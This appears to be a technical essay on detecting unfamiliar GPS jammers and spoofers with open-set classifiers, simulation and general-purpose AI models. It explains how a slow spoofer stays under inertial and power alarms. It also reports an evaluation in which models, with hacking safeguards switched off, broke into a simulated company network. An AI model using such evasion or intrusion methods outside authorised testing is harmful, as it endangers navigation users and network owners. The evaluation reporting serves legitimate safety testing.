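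Success in this practice is weak evidence that a model will recognise truly unseen signals. A model can classify the signal as usual and answer "unknown" only when the label it would otherwise choose is missing from the list. This works in training but fails on an unseen signal when all the known types are listed. On the third split, Zhang and colleagues compared models that started from pretrained language weights with models that started from random ones. Both kinds chose "unknown" correctly about 98 per cent of the time on the shortened lists. However, without the full method's extra radio pretraining, AUROC on unseen types was 92.8 per cent with language weights and 57.5 per cent with random ones.

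How well a new signal type could be detected depended heavily on which types remained in training. When 8PSK was unseen and QPSK was known, OSCAL's classifier labelled 98.8 per cent of 8PSK signals as QPSK, and AUROC for 8PSK was 47.0 per cent, slightly worse than chance. AUROC for 8PSK rose to 89.6 per cent when the researchers also held out QPSK. Adding signal types to a training set can thus make a new signal harder to notice if one of the added types closely resembles it.

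The 90 per cent failure on the last split occurred because the selection procedure chose an early version of the model that mislabelled over a third of one known type. These errors widened the range of scores that counted as normal, lowering the threshold so far that most unseen signals passed as known.

### When detection is possible in principle

Mathematical results explain why unfamiliar signals that closely resemble known ones are troublesome. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only known examples, approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unseen distributions under consideration.

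They proved that this is impossible, under mild conditions, when known and unseen signals can overlap. For instance, an unseen digitally modulated jammer can produce the same picture as partial-band noise, which is a known class. It makes sense to accept the known label if the unseen jammer is rare and to reject it if that jammer is common. Recordings of known jammers contain no information about how common the unseen one is, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

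Even when known and unfamiliar signals don't overlap, a model can't always learn to tell them apart. The proof covers model families of limited flexibility, including many neural networks, when they can accept an unlimited number of different inputs as known. An unseen signal might lie in any gap between the training examples, however small. Fully connected networks can learn the task without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital spectrograms technically meet this condition, but the number of possible greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 shades has about 120,000 digits.

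*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection is not always learnable, even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. This holds even if any model is allowed and the number of examples needed can vary from case to case.

The positive results need stronger assumptions. Suppose every unseen signal lies more than some distance τ from every known one. The method in Garov and Chaudhuri then amounts to accepting a signal only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unseen signal, and it rejects fewer known ones as training examples fill in the known region. Fang and colleagues also found that distance to the nearest training examples works in this setting if the classifier can learn the known classes and the inputs are bounded.

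A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible for images of clearly different subjects in different styles. With jammers, the enemy has some control over the gap, because engineers can design a new waveform to closely resemble a familiar one. Such a waveform is dangerous if it still defeats the filter used against the familiar one.

Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the limits don't come only from a poor choice of threshold.

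### Evidence from jamming

The large comparison used communication signals, not jammers, so its failure rates may not apply to jammers. A staircase sweep could be easier to notice among five simple waveforms than 8PSK is beside QPSK, or harder if the jamming is faint. There is little direct evidence from satellite navigation because, as Zeng and colleagues note, most methods for recognising its jammers are still closed-set.

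Radar researchers have addressed the problem more directly. In *OSCJC*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a system for several jammers transmitting at once, including unknown types that might appear only in wartime. One network learns general features of jamming from varied known examples and marks the region of the time-frequency picture where each component may lie. A second network classifies each region. It is trained to group examples of the same type and separate different types, which should leave empty space where an unknown type can stand out.

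On simulated and experimental data, this system recognised jamming more accurately than earlier open-set methods. Separating detection from identification makes sense, because a detector that has learned what jamming generally looks like may find a new component before the system can identify its type. But the tests covered radar jamming, not GPS jamming, and the unknown types were ones the researchers could already produce.

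Jamming can also make unfamiliar targets harder to notice. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*JointHRRP-Net*, 2026) found that strong mixed jamming caused the features that a radar uses to tell aircraft apart to scatter and overlap. They observe that most open-set tests of such radars use fairly clean signals. A rejection threshold from one of those tests could be badly wrong when the radar is jammed.

### What an alarm is worth

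Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if new jammers are rare. Suppose a receiver records 990 signals of known types and 10 of an unseen type. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known signals flags about 50 of them by mistake. If the detector also accepts as known between 42 and 90 per cent of unseen signals, as OSCAL did, it flags between 1 and 6 of the 10.

An operator would therefore have to examine 51 to 56 alarms to find those few signals, and 2 to 10 per cent of the alarms would be real. Raising the acceptance rate for known signals to 99 per cent would cut the false alarms to 10, but the system would also miss more of the unseen signals.

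The same detector is more useful on a day when the enemy uses the new jammer for half of all transmissions. Of 1,000 signals, it would wrongly flag 25 known ones and correctly flag between 50 and 290 unseen ones, so at least two-thirds of the alarms would be real. But an operator who had learned over months to dismiss alarms might ignore these too.

Repeated recordings also help. A jammer usually transmits for much longer than a millisecond, so the receiver can collect 20 recordings and raise an alarm only if the detector flags at least five. If errors were independent, a known jammer would trigger the alarm in about 0.3 per cent of cases. An unseen jammer would trigger it more than 99 per cent of the time at OSCAL's best setting, but only about 4 per cent of the time at its worst. However, errors on one waveform probably aren't independent, because a network that mistakes one staircase for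 a chirp will tend to make the same mistake with the next 19.

### Measuring the harm instead

A receiver can protect itself from a jammer without recognising that it is new, or even that it is a jammer. Because satellite signals are weaker than the background noise, the total power at the antenna is normally almost constant. A receiver's automatic gain control adjusts amplification to fit the incoming signal to the digitiser's range, so amplification falls when a jammer switches on. Heublein and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues combined gain control with an adaptive notch filter in 2012 to detect interference and characterise its type and power.

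With the figures given earlier for a one-watt jammer at ten kilometres, the jamming power at the receiver is about 250 times the noise power. Total received power therefore rises by about 24 decibels, whatever the jammer's waveform. Average noise power over 20,000 independent samples varies randomly by less than 1 per cent, so even a much weaker jammer would be detectable in principle. But temperature changes and nearby electronics also affect the reading, and engineers have to allow for these effects.

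A power alarm doesn't identify the right filter, but the receiver can try the one the classifier recommends. If the receiver still can't pick up the satellites, either the label was wrong or the filter is inadequate, and an expert should examine the recording. This check flags unfamiliar signals only when the filter fails to restore reception.

Another check compares the GPS position with the one from inertial navigation. Suppose the two normally differ by about 5 metres and the alarm goes off at 16 metres. If a false signal suddenly moves the reported position by 500 metres, the receiver can reject it at once. The check depends on how vehicles move, so it needs no examples of spoofing.

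### What careful spoofing gets past

A careful spoofer starts by imitating the real signals at the receiver's true position. It then raises its power slightly until the receiver follows the false signals, and slowly pulls the computed position away from the true one. A power monitor could easily miss the false signals. Ten of them, each twice as strong as a real one, would raise the total power by about 0.9 decibels if the noise is eighty times as strong as each real signal.

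The inertial check can fail too, because navigation software usually corrects the inertial estimate with GPS. Suppose it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the GPS position every second, and a spoofer pulls that position sideways at speed v. The gap g between them settles where the spoofer's pull balances the correction:

$$g = (1-0.1)\,g + v \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = 10v$$

When the GPS error grows by one metre per second, the gap between the GPS and inertial positions never exceeds 10 metres, so the alarm, set at 16 metres, does not go off. After ten minutes, the vehicle's estimated position is wrong by about 600 metres, and the inertial estimate has shifted almost as far as the GPS position.

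Engineers can keep a second inertial estimate that GPS never corrects. A good aircraft unit drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour, or about 300 metres in ten minutes, so an error of 600 metres in that time might stand out. A spoofer that shifted the position by only 150 metres in ten minutes would stay within the normal drift. Cheap units in small drones drift much faster, so larger spoofing errors could go unnoticed.

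Spoofing is harder than jamming. The spoofer needs quite precise data on the target's position and motion and has to keep its signals aligned with the real ones, which is difficult against a manoeuvring aircraft. False signals from a single transmitter also all arrive from one direction, while real ones come from satellites spread across the sky. An antenna with several elements can check for this, although a spoofer could respond by using several transmitters. Encrypted military signals are even harder to imitate, but a spoofer can record them and rebroadcast them with a delay.

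### Falling back on other sensors

Once a receiver flags GPS as unreliable, the vehicle can navigate with inertial sensors, a camera or radar that matches the ground against a map, or radio beacons on the ground. How well this works depends mostly on how far the vehicle still has to go. If its inertial sensors drift by one nautical mile an hour, an aircraft would be about 30 metres off after a minute and 5.6 kilometres off after three hours. Terrain matching can remove this error, but it works poorly over open sea or featureless ground.

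False alarms therefore do much more harm to some weapons than to others. A bomb in its last minute of flight loses little by ignoring a healthy GPS signal, but a long-range drone with only a cheap inertial unit may miss its target. If the drone abandons GPS whenever received power rises, an enemy can defeat it with a signal that its filters would easily have removed. A better design keeps the receiver running and checks the receiver's position against a landmark before using GPS again, because when strong signals return, they may be coming from a spoofer.

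## Anticipating a jammer from physics, simulation and general-purpose models

Anyone who can describe the staircase jammer can write a program that generates its signal, train a recogniser on the output and pick a suitable filter before an enemy builds the jammer. Recordings are therefore not the only way to prepare for a jammer, and their absence from the training data doesn't mean that a system can't anticipate it.

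A trained recogniser doesn't anticipate new jammers by itself, so engineers have to anticipate them earlier, when they decide what to train and test it on. They can draw on physics, simulation and general-purpose AI models, whose knowledge comes from text. General-purpose models matter most to the argument because they are learned systems too. If one can propose a jammer that nobody has recorded, then some learned systems can anticipate new threats, even if the recogniser inside the receiver can't.

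### What physics rules out

A jammer has to get enough energy into the receiver's band. The basic civilian GPS signal is centred on 1,575.42 MHz, with most of its power in a band about 2 MHz wide. The receiver filters out most energy outside its band, so a jammer transmitting at a distant frequency works only if its signal is strong enough to overload the electronics.

Power limits range. In free space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. One watt at ten kilometres is enough to cancel the gain that a receiver gets from correlation, so the power needed for the same effect at distance d is:

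$$P(d) = 1\ \text{W}\times\left(\frac{d}{10\ \text{km}}\right)^2$$

At 100 km the jammer needs 100 watts. A directional antenna with a gain of 100 cuts this to one watt, but only within a beam about 20 degrees wide. The curve of the Earth also limits the jammer's range. For antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂). A jammer on a 20-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from up to about 60 km away. Beyond that distance, extra power helps much less.

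Spreading a jammer's power over a wider band makes it weaker at each frequency. Ten watts spread over 2 MHz gives 5 watts per megahertz, while the same power spread over 20 MHz gives 0.5 watts per megahertz. Energy concentrated in frequency or time does more harm where it falls, but it is easier to remove. A notch filter can cut out a steady tone, and a receiver can use the GPS signal it picks up between pulses. A jammer that fills the band continuously leaves no such gaps, though an antenna with several elements may still block it. Engineers can work this out for whole families of signals without any recordings.

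The power limit is weaker than it looks, because an enemy can move the jammer closer. By the same formula, a jammer 100 metres from the receiver needs only a ten-thousandth of a watt. Physics also barely restricts the waveform. The recordings that Zeng and colleagues used have 20,000 samples each. If each sample could take only two values, the number of possible signals would have about 6,000 digits.

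Spoofing needs little power, and some attacks may exploit flaws in a receiver's software that physics doesn't describe. Knowledge of physics can speed up learning during a mission, but before first contact it mainly shows which signals are possible and how much harm they could do, not which of them an enemy will choose.

### Training on invented jammers

Simulation can turn some of those possible signals into training examples. Many jamming signals from a single transmitter fit one formula:

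$$s(t) = A(t)\cos\left(2\pi\int_0^t f(u)\,du\right)$$

A(t) is the signal's strength at time t and f(t) is its frequency. If both stay constant, the signal is a single tone. Switching A on and off gives a pulsed tone, a steadily rising f gives a chirp, and an f that climbs in steps gives the staircase. A program that draws A and f at random, within physical limits, will sometimes produce triangular sweeps and staircases even if its author thought of neither. Adding several such signals gives multitones and mixtures.

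Training can use these invented signals even though they have no names. Software can add each one to simulated satellite signals and noise, pass the sum through a model of the receiver, try every available filter and record which one works best. A recogniser trained on these results picks a filter directly. Its list of answers is still fixed, but it covers everything the receiver can do in response, including "no filter works".

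What a model learns in simulation can carry over to new simulated cases, though not for every task. In *Seeing the Invisible*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built software that turns a map coordinate into a three-dimensional city and traces how radio signals spread through it. They trained a model with nine billion parameters on questions about 68 cities and tested it on 17 others. Its overall accuracy rose from 36.0 to 77.5 per cent, and its accuracy on questions about which region has the best radio coverage rose from 27.9 to 89.7 per cent.

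Other questions asked whether a signal could reach a point directly or after bouncing off one wall. The trained model answered "no" every time, which was correct in 52.9 per cent of cases. The same software generated the training and test cities, so the gains are weak evidence of how the model would perform on real streets.

Santos, Queiroz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection*, tested whether small general-purpose models could detect fast radio bursts in simulated and real signals. These bursts are flashes a few milliseconds long, mostly from other galaxies, and appear in a spectrogram as a curved sweep because lower frequencies arrive later. The researchers gave the models a picture and a written description of a burst, without training them on bursts. The better model classified 94.05 per cent of 2,000 simulated pictures correctly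 but found only 28.5 per cent of 600 real bursts. According to published results, a specialised detector working from the original data found 95.7 per cent of the bursts in the same files.

The typical simulated burst was nearly 30 times as bright as the typical real one. When the researchers compared bursts of equal brightness, the detection rates agreed to within a few percentage points. The simulation apparently got the shape of the bursts roughly right but made them far too bright. The experiment shows that a simulated test can overstate a model's performance. It doesn't show how training on simulated bursts affects a model, because nobody had trained these models on them. Engineers who invent jammers could easily make the same mistake by generating mostly strong signals. Faint signals should make up a large share, especially since training on faint signals carried over to clear ones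 in the Fraunhofer hall, but not the other way round.

A simulator also covers only what its formula, ranges and receiver model allow. If it generates one transmitter at a time, it won't produce two that take turns transmitting to confuse an antenna. If its receiver model leaves out a software flaw, simulated jamming won't reveal it.

### Knowledge from text

Large language models learn from text, and vision-language models also learn from images. Their training data may include engineering textbooks, research papers and product manuals, which makes the phrase "never trained on this jammer" ambiguous. Radar engineers have long used waveforms that step from one frequency to the next, so a model could have learned a good deal about the staircase without training on any recording of a jammer that transmits it.

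A general-purpose model can also combine facts that nobody has put together. If engineers tell it that a filter needs ten microseconds to follow a change of frequency, it might suggest a jammer that changes frequency every five. People can make this inference too, but a model can go through many more combinations of filters, parts and tactics. It lacks information that armed forces keep secret, and its suggestions may be physically impossible or useless, so someone has to check them.

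A written description can produce a rough detector. The models in the burst experiment raised no more than five false alarms on 1,000 real recordings without a burst. When Santos and colleagues rewrote the instruction, the same models sorted simulated pictures into bursts, interference and plain noise with up to 86.0 per cent accuracy. A force could describe an imagined jammer in the same way and have a rough detector for it the same day, though the detector would probably miss faint signals, as these models did.

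### Unfamiliar games and an unfamiliar network

General-purpose models have become much better at handling unfamiliar situations during 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The leading AI models scored under 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. The Decoder later reported a score of 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the official setup.

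In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent on an adapted setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was also the first model to score 100 per cent on the adapted setup.

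GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and planned its moves from them. On the adapted setup, it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. When testers also let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards and moving patrols, including one that compared its predictions with what happened.

These games test learning by interaction. In war, that learning would normally begin at first contact, but a force can start it earlier by using a simulation of its own receiver as the unfamiliar environment. The model can try waveforms on the simulated receiver, see which ones break its lock on the satellites, and form a theory of why.

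ARC Prize cautions that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the model's ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A simulated receiver resembles these games because it follows fixed rules and either keeps its position or loses it. Guessing what an enemy will build is much more open-ended.

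A hacking test comes closer to the search for unrecorded threats. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders analysed likely threats, reviewed the security design and did not plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run and did original security research in the process. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

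The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the models found ways in that nobody had planted, which is good evidence that a general-purpose model can find attacks its testers haven't recorded.

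A model's success at finding attacks on computer networks is less direct evidence about jamming. Trying an attack on a network shows quickly and exactly whether it works, whereas testing one on a simulated receiver may give the wrong result. Finding an attack that works also differs from predicting which attack an enemy will use. This matters less if the defender can fix every weakness the model finds, but a receiver with limited power and a few filters probably can't resist every attack.

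### Radio maps

Models that are good at games and hacking may not be good at radio tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving 19 vision-language models, none trained on the task, RadioVISTA, a set of 1,200 questions about the 17 test cities. Guessing would score 27.4 per cent. The five proprietary models scored between 63.2 and 89.7 per cent, and the best of the 14 open models scored 47.4 per cent.

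| Model | All tasks | Does a direct or one-bounce path exist? | New best region found, out of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.7% | 76.5% | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.7% | 61.8% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.9% | 64.7% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.3% | 61.8% | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63.2% | 47.1% | 4 |
| Guessing | 27.4% | 50.0% | about 3 |

The last column is the most relevant to anticipation. In these questions, a model was given a map of signal strength and had to pick which of four regions would have the best coverage after a change, such as adding reflections from walls. The best region changed in only 11 of 306 questions, so always picking the best region on the map would have scored 96.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored slightly less, at 94.8 per cent.

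On the 11 questions where copying fails, GPT-6 Astra got four right and Claude Opus 5.5 got seven. Pure guessing would get at least four right about 29 per cent of the time, and at least seven less than 1 per cent of the time. Eleven questions are too few to rank the models, but high scores on coverage clearly reflect map reading more than prediction. To find where a jammer hidden behind buildings could reach, a force would do better to have the model run a radio simulator than to trust its judgement of the picture.

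### Radio signals as pictures and as text

RadioVISTA tests where signals go. *Seeing Radio* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise signals by their appearance. The models saw pictures of 57 types of radio modulation and had to choose each name from ten options. Without training for the task, the three models scored between about 10 and 18 per cent, where guessing would score 10. Two labelled pictures of each option raised the best score to only 36 per cent. After training on 40,000 pictures of simulated signals, the two open models reached about 90 per cent.

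The researchers then left 16 of the 57 types out of training. Overall accuracy fell from 89.55 to 78.90 per cent, but that figure includes the 41 familiar types. If all types were equally common in the test and accuracy on the familiar ones didn't change, the model named about 52 per cent of the unfamiliar signals correctly. It would have got roughly a third of them right by ruling out the types it knew and guessing among the rest, so it probably recognised something in the new signals. However, the correct name was always among the ten options, so somebody must already have thought of the new type.

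Small language models do much worse when they get a signal as text. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 11 modulations, the eight systems that used text prompts correctly named between 4 and 67 per cent of known signals. One scored 11 per cent with nine types to choose from, the same as guessing. The eight systems were also close to chance at separating known from unseen signals, with AUROC between 40 and 62 per cent.

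OSCAL, which feeds the signal itself into a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, correctly identified 93 to 98 per cent of known signals. Two of the text systems had also been trained on radio signals but scored no more than 42 per cent, and models with seven billion parameters mostly did worse than those with 0.6 billion. The most likely explanation is that the text had lost the details that distinguish one modulation from another. A larger model couldn't recover them from the same text, but it might request the signal samples and write a program to analyse them.

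*Multimodal-to-Text Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models Using Feature Embeddings* (Manjunath, Heublein and colleagues, 2025) applied a general-purpose vision-language model to GNSS jamming. For each new recording, software retrieved similar labelled recordings from a store and added them to the question. The system identified the type of interference with 96.87 per cent accuracy, against 96.15 for an earlier network. Without the retrieved examples, the model described jamming in general terms and didn't interpret the picture it was given. The accuracy therefore depended on past recordings of the same kinds of jammer, which a force facing a new kind wouldn't have.

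The radio-signal experiments used small models, some from 2025, so they are poor evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would read a jamming spectrogram. From the results so far, large models seem more useful for proposing jammers and testing them in simulation than small untrained models are for recognising them.

### A model too large for the receiver

One objection is that a shell or small drone can't carry such a model. Its battery may supply only a few watts, and jamming can cut the data link to a computer elsewhere. A shell may also be in the air for only a minute or two, whereas the fastest break-in on the Zero Energy network took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9.

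Smaller models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Manjunath and colleagues' system needed less than 50 milliseconds per recording, but it ran on server graphics cards that can draw 300 watts each. The better model in the burst experiment was designed for mobile devices, yet it took 2.7 seconds per picture on a powerful workstation. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, ARC Prize gave an early award to a small open model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running code. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa went on to win with a score of 72.56 per cent. Its solution runs offline, which solves the data link problem but not the power problem.

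The better answer is to run the model months before the flight. Engineers give it the receiver's design, the physical limits and a list of parts the enemy can buy. It proposes waveforms, and a simulator tests them against the receiver. Engineers discard the impossible ones, check the most damaging on real hardware, add some to the training data and keep others for testing. The receiver then carries only a small recogniser and a better set of filters.

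The search could be cheap. The AI Security Institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. If a run searching for jammers cost the same, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, just over half the cost of one successful Excalibur strike in January 2023. Testing on real hardware would be an additional cost, probably larger than that of the model runs.

An enemy can run the same search. If both sides use similar models, the enemy's most obvious ideas will probably be on the defender's list too. The enemy can discard those and look for stranger ones, but the resulting jammer may be weaker or harder to build. Training on an invented waveform could also make a similar real one harder to recognize as new, as QPSK did with 8PSK in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. This matters little if the same filter works on both.

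### Checking imagined threats against real ones

None of these experiments measured how often the threats a model imagined matched those an enemy later used. A breach of Zero Energy shows that an attack works on one network, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows skill at unfamiliar games, but neither gives the probability that a list of threats drawn up today will include next year's jammer.

A force could measure this with sealed predictions. In January, a general-purpose model would generate 200 jamming waveforms, and engineers would prepare a countermeasure for each. When a new jammer appeared, they would test whether any of those countermeasures worked against it, rather than whether its waveform resembled a predicted one.

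The force would also need lists of the same length from human specialists and from a random generator, since a list of 200 is likely to contain some matches by chance. Suppose ten new jammers appear during the year. If the model's countermeasures work on seven of them and the random generator's work on six, the model has added little, and with only ten cases the difference could easily be chance. If the random generator's work on only one, the model has done much better than chance.

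Testing the model on old jammers would be quicker but less reliable. The training data of a model released in late 2026 may include reports of a jammer that appeared in 2024, in which case the model could seem to predict the jammer while only repeating those reports. A model whose training data predates the jammer would avoid this problem, but its score could understate what current models can do. Even a good score would show only that the model can foresee threats, and armed forces have been unprepared for threats they foresaw.

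## Learning a new jammer after first contact

Even a well-prepared force will sometimes meet a jammer missing from its training data. It then has to record the signal, recognise that it is new, label it, retrain the model or edit the threat library, test the update, and distribute it. Until a receiver gets the update, the jammer may work as well against that receiver as it did on the first day.

### The update cycle

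Recording is difficult because radio data take up so much space. *Few-Shot Learning with Uncertainty-based Quadruplet Selection for Interference Classification in GNSS Data* (Ott, Heublein and colleagues, 2024) describes a station on a motorway bridge that takes 62.5 million samples a second. At two bytes a sample, continuous recording would fill 450 gigabytes an hour, so the station saves only 20 milliseconds at a time, when the received energy triggers it. That trigger suits jammers but could miss a careful spoofer. Shells and attack drones also don't return, so the force needs a data link to send back their recordings or another receiver nearby to make its own.

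Someone then has to pick out the new signal from everything else recorded that day. An open-set detector may have flagged it, or an analyst may wonder why a drone lost its position while its filter was running.

Labelling takes expert time. At the Fraunhofer institute, specialists used satellite signal strength and amplifier gain to find suspicious recordings, then sorted them by hand into 11 classes. Labelling mistakes are easy to make. In *Federated Learning with MMD-based Early Stopping for Adaptive GNSS Interference Classification*, Gaikwad, Heublein and colleagues (2024) cut each 20-millisecond recording into one-millisecond pieces and gave every piece the same label. One recording began with random noise, which their model misclassified. The 20 pieces also come from a single encounter, so a model learns much less from them than it would from 20 separate encounters.

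For a military receiver, the most useful label may be the filter that restores reception. Engineers can find it by playing the recording into a spare receiver and trying each filter in turn. Meanwhile, commanders can change tactics, for example by routing drones around the jammer. US joint doctrine distinguishes between changes in tactics, software and hardware, and tactics are usually the quickest to change.

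The available figures for how long an update takes measure different things:

| Route | What changes | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a new F-35 mission data load on the ground | The aircraft's threat library and related settings | Several months, including testing |
| Training the recogniser of Ott and colleagues | All of its roughly 11 million weights | 11.4 hours of computing |
| Learning in flight | A small part of the model | Seconds or faster, as a requirement |

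The first figure comes from F-35 reports of the late 2010s by the Pentagon's operational test office, which blamed cumbersome tools for how long the work took. That figure covers a complete load for a region, so correcting one entry should take less time. The last figure comes from a lecture by Haigh and describes how quickly systems in combat need to respond, not how quickly any system has learned a new jammer.

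Computing time is a small part of the first route. If a mission data load takes three months, 11.4 hours of computing is about half a per cent of that. The F-35's library and a jamming recogniser are different systems, but the comparison suggests that faster training alone would save little time. Faster labelling and testing could save more.

### Recognising a jammer from a few examples

Few-shot learning reduces the number of recordings a model needs. In a common design, the prototypical network, a neural network already trained on other jammers turns each recording x into a list of numbers, f(x). Ott and colleagues use 512 numbers. For each class k, software averages the lists from its n_k stored examples to get a prototype, c_k, and gives a new recording the label of the nearest prototype:

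$$c_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} f(x_i),\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_k \lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert$$

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the prototypes were (2, 3) for a chirp, (1, 7) for a pulsed tone and (6, 2) for the staircase jammer. A new recording at (5, 3) is 1.4 units from the staircase, 3 from the chirp and 5.7 from the pulsed tone, so the software labels it "staircase". Adding the staircase jammer required only storing an average, with no training. One recording could have served as the prototype, but averaging five independent ones cuts its random error by 55 per cent.

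Ott and colleagues tried to improve the lists. They trained their network on groups of four recordings: a reference, another of the same type, one of a similar type and one of a clearly different type. Training taught the network to place the recording of the same type nearest to the reference and the clearly different one farthest away. To find types that the network confused, they measured how much ten separately trained networks disagreed.

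Jamming examples can be very scarce. The motorway data contain 197,574 recordings without interference and only 253 with it, divided among eight kinds of interference with 9 to 79 recordings each. The method reached 97.66 per cent accuracy, but nearly all the recordings are clean, as in the highway tests described earlier, so that figure is little evidence of how well the method recognises jamming.

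Recall and precision are more informative. Recall, the share of interference that the method found, was 0.929, but precision, the share of its interference reports that were correct, was only 0.151. A fifth of the data went into the test set, which would include about 50 interference recordings. At these rates, the method would find about 47 of them and make about 260 incorrect reports.

The new classes also resembled the training classes. In the split that the paper reports in detail, the researchers held back a pulsed signal, a tone, a chirp and a double chirp, but the training classes included another pulsed signal, an out-of-band tone and another chirp. This is closer to meeting a variant of a known jammer than to meeting the staircase.

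Later work on the same recordings did better on the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The precision and recall above give an F1 of about 0.26. Gaikwad and colleagues reached 0.46 with a system of four roadside stations. Each station learned a different new kind of interference and sent its model weights to a central computer, which averaged them. On recordings from a second highway, the system reached 0.823. The experiments differ too much to compare directly. Gaikwad and colleagues still call for more labelled examples of jamming.

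A general-purpose model can also use a few examples without any change to its weights. Manjunath and colleagues' system adds similar labelled recordings from a store to each question, so engineers could introduce a new jammer by adding its recordings to that store. The model might still confuse the new jammer with an older one.

### Keeping the old jammers

Developers can also retrain the network itself on the new recordings. Adding classes one after another in this way is called continual learning. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the adjustments for new classes overwrite what the network learned about old ones.

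Raichur, Heublein and colleagues measured this on the motorway data in *Bayesian Learning-driven Prototypical Contrastive Loss for Class-Incremental Learning* (2024). They trained a network first on the clean recordings, then on two kinds of interference at a time. After each step, they tested it on all the classes it had been trained on so far.

| Method | Accuracy after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 5 | Final F1 |
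| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retraining | 96.06% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.033 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 95.99% | 0.49% | 0.04% | 0.071 |
| Learning without forgetting | 96.40% | 52.39% | 2.52% | 0.026 |
| Replay | 94.55% | 95.97% | 95.75% | 0.594 |
| Raichur and colleagues' method | 96.74% | 96.16% | 96.18% | 0.601 |

With ordinary retraining, accuracy collapsed at the second step. The network trained only on pulsed interference in that step, and afterwards it no longer recognised the clean recordings that made up almost all of the test.

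Elastic weight consolidation tries to prevent this by making important weights expensive to change. If L_new is the error on the new recordings, θ_i a weight, θ_i* its old value and F_i an estimate of how much the old classes depend on it, training minimises:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty barely helped here. Learning without forgetting, which trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new recordings, only slowed the decline.

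Replay, a simple method, worked much better. The software keeps some old recordings and mixes them with the new ones. The method of Raichur and colleagues also keeps old recordings, but adds network layers and a training rule that separates the classes more clearly. Its final F1 was only slightly higher than plain replay's.

The motorway test favoured replay in one respect, because the memory had room for every jamming recording the system had met. It held 2,000 recordings, or about 180 for each of the 11 classes, and no kind of interference had more than 79, so the system could discard only clean recordings. In a test with 100 kinds of photograph, a memory of the same size held only 20 per class by the end, and average accuracy over the ten steps was 52.90 per cent for replay and 70.43 per cent for the researchers' method. A threat library with hundreds of emitters might resemble the photograph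 test more closely.

Replay also gives a force a reason to keep recordings of jammers that seem obsolete. Two thousand recordings would take up about 250 megabytes if stored as 8-bit pictures of the size these researchers used, which is small enough to carry on an aircraft. But if the aircraft crashed, an enemy who recovered the wreck could learn which of its own signals the force had recorded.

### Retraining only the last layer

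A third approach leaves most of the network alone. Haigh points out that deep networks can't learn from a single example online, although they are good at extracting features from raw signals. Her solution is to train the network before the mission, freeze its weights, and retrain only the last step or a small, fast classifier that uses the network's output. In the last layer, the score for class k is:

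$$z_k=w_k\cdot f(x)+b_k$$

A new class needs a new set of weights w_k and a constant b_k. With 512 features, that makes 513 numbers, compared with about 11 million in the whole network. Gaikwad and colleagues report that their full network is 45 megabytes, which would take about ten hours to send over a slow military link of 10 kilobits per second. A complete last layer for 12 classes is about 25 kilobytes and would take 20 seconds.

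Ott and colleagues offer some evidence for retraining a small part of a model. They added one layer to a standard network and trained it further on the new classes. Its F2 score, which weights recall more than precision, rose from 0.281 to 0.520, compared with 0.431 for their few-shot method. They attribute the rise to the extra training data, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better when only one or two recordings exist. They also found that simple added layers generally did better than elaborate ones.

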